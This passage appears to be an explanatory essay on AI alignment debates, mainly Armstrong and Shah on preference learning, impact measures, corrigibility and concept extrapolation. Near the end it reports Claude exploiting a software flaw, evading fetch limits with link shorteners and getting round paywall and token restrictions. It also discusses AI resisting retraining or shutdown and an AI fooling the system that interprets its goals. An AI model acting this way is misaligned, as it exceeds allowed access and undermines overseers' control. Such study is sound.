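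He also argues that this part of human values is easier to define than the whole. People disagree a great deal about morality, but much less about how a low-impact AI should behave. He told the Future of Life Institute that Hitler, Gandhi and the comic-book villain Thanos would all recognise a low-impact AI. This concedes a lot to Shah, because if a low-impact or corrigible AI needs only the preferences that nearly everyone shares, its designers can build it without first synthesising any individual's U_H.

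Alex Turner did not accept even the smaller claim. He argued that Armstrong had framed the problem wrongly by asking how much an action changes the world's value according to some utility function. Turner would instead ask how much the action changes an agent's ability to achieve various goals.

Suppose an AI has a 0.8 chance of achieving each of three unrelated goals, such as growing tomatoes, building a bridge and finding a new prime number. Turning on a yellow light leaves all three chances at 0.8. A nuclear war cuts each to 0.1, so the total change is 3 × 0.7 = 2.1. By this measure, the war is the high-impact action, although nobody has told the AI that people dislike war. Now suppose the AI has a fourth goal, keeping the yellow light off, which it could achieve with certainty. Turning on the light changes the total by 1, but the war still changes it by 2.1.

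That answers Armstrong's example as long as every goal counts on the same scale from 0 to 1. If the fourth goal keeps its enormous penalty, it outweighs the other three and the yellow light is the worse action again. Armstrong warns that assumptions in the model can hide a definition of what matters, and the choice of goals and scales could be such an assumption. Still, a designer can put all the goals on one scale without knowing anything about human values, so Turner's approach seems able to identify some catastrophes. It would do worse with smaller harms, because an AI that deletes a family's only photographs, for example, is still just as able to pursue a goal like growing tomatoes.

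Shah had his own doubts about impact measures, which he thought would either fail to prevent catastrophes or stop the AI from doing anything useful. But he didn't think Armstrong's argument worked against corrigibility. He compared it to theorems in computer science showing that no method can solve every case of a problem. Programmers often get decent results on such problems because the cases they meet are not the worst ones. Similarly, an AI that has learned sensible concepts would probably not treat a yellow light as the worst thing in the world. Shah thought informal reasoning like this could justify confidence in a good outcome, though not confidence that the chance of failure was below one in a billion. He agreed that designers would have to define what matters to get that level of assurance.

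Armstrong said his view came mainly from trying to make these ideas work and running into the same problem each time. In a later exchange, another researcher suggested giving an AI a list of warning signs, such as "I'm causing destruction" or "the supervisor wouldn't like this". The AI would reject any plan that matched one of them by more than 1%, and do nothing if no plan passed. Armstrong asked what the AI should do if its actions would decide which of two advanced AI designs people deployed, when both would take the world into unfamiliar territory. The researcher replied that it should ask its supervisor. A third participant worried that an AI searching for plans that pass this test would find ones that break rules nobody had thought to write down.

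Formal work on corrigibility has since moved towards something like Armstrong's simplified preferences. One recent proposal gives an agent five separate utility terms, for deference to people, preserving access to the off switch, truthfulness, low impact and a limited reward for doing its task. Their weights are so far apart that no gain on a less important term can make up for a loss on a more important one. The low-impact term builds on Turner's measure. The proposal includes a proof that the agent is corrigible in a simple one-round game about switching it off. A second theorem bounds the chance of a safety violation for agents that act over many steps, create further agents and have learned each term slightly wrongly.

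The proposal partly fits both views. It uses a utility function, as Armstrong would want, and some of the function's terms describe things people care about. But designers can write the function without extracting a person's mental models or combining that person's conflicting wishes. The proposal's guarantees hold only if the agent learns the five terms accurately enough, and learning truthfulness or low impact may require much of the knowledge Armstrong has in mind.

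Hudson (2025) works on a problem that arises earlier, during training. An AI that has only partly learned its intended goal may resist further training, because most goals are easier to achieve if the AI keeps them. Hudson calls a goal corrigible if it gives the AI no incentive to avoid proper updates or shutdown, and presents a method for constructing such goals. He says that no earlier work had specified goals that were both corrigible and competitive with ordinary ones. So corrigibility was not yet a worked-out alternative when Shah pointed to more tractable approaches in 2019. But Hudson's aim fits Shah's view well, since an AI that accepts correction lets people change their minds about what they want.

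AI companies have not waited for a definition either. In its published Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to follow instructions from developers and users within limits set by the company, and to work out what people intend when an instruction is unclear. A model that does this is much closer to Shah's helpful assistant than to an AI that maximises U_H. The Model Spec describes the behaviour OpenAI wants, so it can't show that the approach is safe. It also relies on the model's judgement in cases the instructions don't cover, which are often the cases where Armstrong thinks people have no settled preference for the model to find.

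## Can general training replace a hand-built procedure?

When a company asks a model to judge what people intend, it relies on what the model learned in training. Nobody gave the model a procedure like Armstrong's for extracting and combining preferences. In the 2019 critique that Shah endorsed, Steiner suggested that leaving more of the work to training might be better.

Steiner liked the agenda more than most proposals for learning values, but he thought it was mainly a list of human-designed parts. He compared it to early image recognition, where researchers spent years on hand-designed features and formal reasoning before much larger models with far more computing power finally worked. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls this the bitter lesson: general methods that use a lot of computation beat methods built on human-designed structure. Steiner proposed dropping some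 of the agenda's details and letting big models solve those problems instead.

Steiner distrusted the agenda's use of meta-preferences, among other parts. People often say things about how to reason about their values that would be disastrous if an AI acted on them. He thought the agenda needs such statements only because it asks people many isolated questions and never builds a model of the person that could keep the answers consistent.

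His second criticism also applies to simply training a bigger model. Human values appear only at a certain level of description, more abstract than biology and less abstract than population statistics. With enough resources, a model scored only on its predictions will move to a lower level if that predicts better. It might always correctly predict from a man's neurons whether he will visit his mother, without containing anything that corresponds to "he loves her".

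Steiner argued that letting people type to the model would not fix this, because their words would no longer refer to the concepts they had in mind. He allowed that a workaround might exist in practice. But nobody could say in a principled way what it would mean for an AI's concepts to match a person's, so he compared the agenda to a blueprint for a dam by someone who had not yet studied water and steel.

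### Armstrong's reply to the bitter lesson

Lucas Perry raised the bitter lesson, without naming Shah, when he interviewed Armstrong for the Future of Life Institute in September 2019. Armstrong replied that the lesson holds where people know what they are trying to achieve. Designers of a game-playing program, for example, can compare a hand-built version with a learned one by checking which wins more often. But there is no correct answer to check a synthesis of someone's preferences against. If people had that answer, he said, they would more or less have solved the problem already.

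He gave the example of a regulariser, the part of a training method that penalises complicated answers. In image recognition, designers can try a strong penalty and a weak one, and keep whichever classifies new images better. If the data are instead about a woman who cares about her friends, music, fairness and her garden, a strong penalty might reduce all this to a desire for pleasure, while a weak one would keep all four. More data about her cannot show which summary is better, because that depends on how much simplification is acceptable. Armstrong wants a weak penalty because he thinks losing a real value is worse than keeping an untidy set of them. He builds in structure mostly to rule out disasters of this kind.

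Armstrong also thinks structure helps an AI learn from mistakes. People's choices are a bad guide to what they want when they act irrationally, as are their words when they have a reason to lie. Designers could give an AI a list of such cases, but Armstrong would also explain that in each one the choice or statement doesn't match the person's mental model. He expects an AI to generalise better from this explanation than from a list.

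An experiment that Shah summarised in his newsletter partly supports both sides. It compared ways for a robot to deal with a person. One method assumed that the person was pursuing a goal, and another learned to predict the person with a general-purpose model. The first method needed less data and worked better when conditions changed. With enough data the general model did better, especially when the assumptions about the person were badly wrong, which fits the bitter lesson. But the experimenters could measure how well the robot did, so Armstrong would expect the lesson to hold in this case. He worries most about futures unlike anything in the data, where the method with built-in assumptions may have the advantage.

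### Can people's judgements serve as the missing measure?

Armstrong's reply is weaker than it looks, because he told Perry that his own work would be very experimental in practice and that people would be checking the outcomes. He also described someone torn between two moral theories, maximising total happiness and maximising average happiness. A powerful AI might create a very different future if it weighted them 45 to 55 instead of 50 to 50. Armstrong thinks the quality of the future should hardly change, and he measures quality, somewhat informally, by people's current preferences. If people can judge the results of his synthesis this way, they can also judge the results of a learned one, and designers can train on their answers.

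One proposal for doing this has the AI find every plausible way to generalise from people's past answers, then construct cases where these generalisations disagree and ask about them. For example, a patient's past answers may fit both "keep me alive as long as possible" and "keep me alive while I recognise my family". The two agree about a broken leg but not about advanced dementia, so the AI asks about dementia. A critic pointed out that the AI would be asking people the hardest questions and treating their answers as strong evidence. The patient might answer confidently today and say the opposite next week.

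Some pessimists claim more broadly that reality corrects an AI's false beliefs but not its bad preferences. An AI that overestimates a bridge's strength will see it fall, but nothing comparable happens to an AI that wants the wrong thing. One commenter answered that training can correct both, because if half the examples reward doing the right thing, training penalizes bad preferences as much as bad predictions.

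That seems correct for any case people can grade. Their judgements can therefore do much of what Armstrong said nothing could do, at least for familiar situations and obvious disasters. People can't choose between two syntheses that look equally good today but diverge in situations nobody can imagine. Armstrong's reply still holds for those situations, but his hand-built defaults have no more evidence to support them there than a learned system would.

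### Would a superintelligent AI know what people want?

Shah argued for general training on the grounds that the theorem is a problem only for explicit preference-learning systems. In the comments on Armstrong's post, he imagined a superintelligent AI that people had built without thinking about grounded preferences at all, and asked whether it would really not "know" what people wanted it to do.

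Armstrong thought general training would not replace a hand-built procedure. An AI trained this way could learn what people say they want, or what they would agree they want after reflection, but without added assumptions neither counts as what they want. Take a smoker who says she wants to quit, lights a cigarette, and would decide after long reflection that she enjoys smoking too much to stop. An AI can know all of this and still have to choose which part counts as what she wants. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* points out that an AI must make this choice to satisfy people's preferences, though not to predict them.

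In *Learning human preferences* (2020), Armstrong considered whether looking inside an agent would be enough to identify its preferences. Suppose we can read its whole program, but without labels showing which module holds its beliefs, which holds its preferences and which selects its actions. Simplicity is again a poor guide, because the simplest labelling may treat "beliefs" and "preferences" as modules that only pass information along, and call everything else the "action selector". That labelling avoids having to specify the real boundaries. Armstrong would rule it out by adding what people know about preferences, such as that they usually change more slowly than beliefs. He argued that somebody has to add such judgements explicitly at some level, for instance as labelled examples.

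One reader doubted this, because preferences are useful for prediction and an AI might discover them for itself. For example, hockey teams switch ends between periods. Someone who assumes that each team wants to score has to update only which net it is attacking, while someone without that idea has to describe the players' movements again. Armstrong replied that people find it easy to separate what a team wants from which net it is attacking because they already have a theory of mind, a built-in understanding of other people's mental states. He said an AI without one might not find this easy, but he agreed that it might and thought the question was worth testing.

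He described an optimistic scenario in which an AI needs only a few labelled examples to tell preferences, beliefs and biases apart. In his pessimistic scenario, the three are so entangled that even many examples are not enough. Anchoring is easy to classify as a bias. Racial bias is harder to classify because it may resemble a preference more than it resembles anchoring.

A reader suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. If someone watches videos until three in the morning and later disapproves of it, the mismatch probably comes from bias, since the same preferences shape both the action and the judgment. The comparison could reduce the number of labels an AI needs, but it would miss any bias that affects a person's actions and approval equally.

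Shah agreed that assumptions are necessary. He had tried to learn people's goals and how they fall short of them at the same time, and he told Filan (2020), host of the AXRP podcast, that this is impossible without added assumptions. He and Armstrong disagreed about where the assumptions would come from. In a discussion of Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*, Shah said that many of his disagreements probably came down to how people would build powerful AI. If it consists of explicit algorithms for planning and reasoning, somebody has to write the part that handles preferences. Shah could imagine powerful AI coming from learning alone, in which case nobody would write that part.

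### What language models get from human text

Armstrong later agreed that learning from text can supply many of the assumptions. Russell had questioned whether the theorem matters in practice, since it would be ridiculous to suppose that Garry Kasparov was trying to lose a 1997 game against the chess computer Deep Blue and won by mistake. Armstrong replied in *Large language models can provide “normative assumptions” for learning human preferences* that he had tried to lose to his young daughter and had sometimes failed. A weak move can be evidence of different goals in different contexts.

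Armstrong tested whether GPT-3, an early large language model, could infer different goals from the same chess move in different situations. In one prompt, Kasparov made an inferior queen move against Deep Blue with $700,000 at stake. In another, he made the same move against his young daughter to encourage her to play. GPT-3 answered that Kasparov definitely wanted to win the first game, but in the second he probably cared more about his daughter enjoying herself. Armstrong concluded that language models learn people's normative assumptions from their writing and can use them to infer goals from behaviour. His theorem still holds, because human text contains explanations of behaviour as well as records of it.

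This concedes much of Shah's point, since nobody had designed GPT-3 to learn preferences. But the test was easy, because the second prompt explicitly included Kasparov's wish to encourage his daughter. A reader also found that the sensible answers came from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. The original version gave creative answers that were of little use here. The assumptions may already have been in the text, but someone still had to choose whose feedback to use to draw them out.

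By 2026 many researchers took it for granted that models understand human values. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that in 2019, when systems such as AlphaGo Zero learned by playing millions of games against themselves, leading researchers were still debating whether AI would ever understand them. Training on vast amounts of human text changed that. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who has worked at two AI safety organisations, told Transformer that models now understand human values "fairly innately". Anthropic relies on this when it trains its model Claude on a written constitution, because a model must know what "harmless" means before a rule about harmlessness can guide it.

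Steiner's worry about prediction has so far mattered less than he feared, probably because the models predict text that people wrote using human concepts. A concept of grief helps a model continue a widower's letter more than simulating neurons would. But his argument was about models with almost unlimited resources, and it may still apply to systems that learn mostly from cameras and instruments.

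Text also leaves gaps. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) points out that people care about much more than their actions can ever show, so an AI has to predict most of their values from a small sample. He argues that it can do so because values have a rational structure, which lets it infer some values from others. For instance, a father who values his daughter's health will care about a polluted river once he learns that she swims in it. He would build this structure into the AI with a formal model of how beliefs and desires fit together. That is more design than Steiner wanted, though a language model might learn the same pattern from the many stories and arguments in which people reason this way.

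### Knowing and complying

Shah acknowledged that an AI that knows what people want may still not act on it. Many people in AI safety always considered this the real danger. They expected a superintelligent AI to understand human values as well as it understands chemistry, but doubted that it would care about those values.

Recent models already do things their developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Claude also got around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact,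 and considers them much less severe than security incidents it reported earlier that year.

Claude may have understood that the fee was meant to keep out anyone who had not paid, and gone ahead anyway. Or it may have treated the fee as a technical obstacle, like a broken link. We cannot tell which from its actions alone, because Armstrong's theorem applies to AI systems as much as to people. General training either taught Claude what the fee was for without making it comply, or left gaps in its understanding of what people want, even in quite ordinary situations.

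Neither explanation is much of an argument for U_H, because developers would still have to get a model to act on U_H. The cases do support Shah's hope that people can correct mistakes while they are small. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, told Transformer that developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models. But he said developers are still working "on easy mode", because the models are not yet really superhuman.

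### When familiar concepts break down

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, which proposes that AI follow norms instead of preferences, challenges the assumptions that people roughly maximise expected utility, that a utility function can represent their preferences, and that preferences adequately represent their values. Armstrong never made the first assumption, and he knows that he has to construct the utility function. The third assumption is a bigger problem for him. Someone who values kindness has an idea of what makes an act kind, as well as a ranking of acts from kind to cruel, and can apply that idea to acts that no ranking includes. A language model can pick up the idea from how people talk about kindness, but a list of comparisons may leave it out.

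Armstrong's later work was about concepts like this. Even in his post on language models, he warned that an AI might not mean what people mean by "human" or "flourishing", and might extend those words badly to new situations. A reader expected capable models to have little trouble with either problem. Armstrong answered that an AI told to ensure human flourishing has an easier job if it can shift the meaning of the words. The reader replied that such a shift happens only if the AI also controls the system that interprets them. Armstrong thought an AI without such control would have a reason to fool the interpreter instead.

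By his 2022 interview with AXRP, Armstrong was running a company, Aligned AI, to work on extending concepts to new situations, which he calls concept extrapolation. In one of his examples, an AI learns from pictures in which every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it and every other face has the word "sad". Later the AI gains the ability to change the words, and its original goal no longer determines whether it should produce smiles or the word "happy". Armstrong wants the AI to notice that the two no longer always appear together and to generate a candidate goal for each.

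An AI can learn from unlabeled pictures which candidate features to consider. Suppose it learns to tell a zero above another zero from a one above another one. People see two features that distinguish the pictures, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve in the picture would also work. If the AI then sees many unlabeled pictures of a zero above a one, it can work out that the useful division is between top and bottom.

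Armstrong's group did this with gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks. He also told AXRP that the difficulty of extending human values is much more an experimental question than a theoretical one. This is much closer to Steiner's position than the 2019 agenda was.

Someone still has to choose between the candidates, and the lack of a measure is again a problem for human values. Armstrong suggests hedging by giving each candidate diminishing returns. Suppose an AI divides a fixed stock of resources between two candidate values, weighted 0.55 and 0.45, and each unit of resources produces one unit of value. If it maximises the weighted sum, it spends everything on the first, but if it maximises the weighted sum of the logarithms, it spends 55% on the first and 45% on the second. A small error in the weights then makes only a small difference. Armstrong points out that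 nobody knows how many lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth, but most people's answers would leave a world with both art and living people.

Hedging does not work when the candidates are exact opposites. Filan, who was interviewing Armstrong, imagined one candidate in which he always wants a high bank balance and another in which he wants a low one once the record of Bitcoin transactions reaches a certain length. Armstrong would ignore the second unless something in Filan's behaviour or preferences hinted at it. He admitted that this relies on human judgement about which changes in the world are relevant. A model trained on human text may well have learned that judgement for bank balances, but it has much less to learn from about situations people have never discussed.
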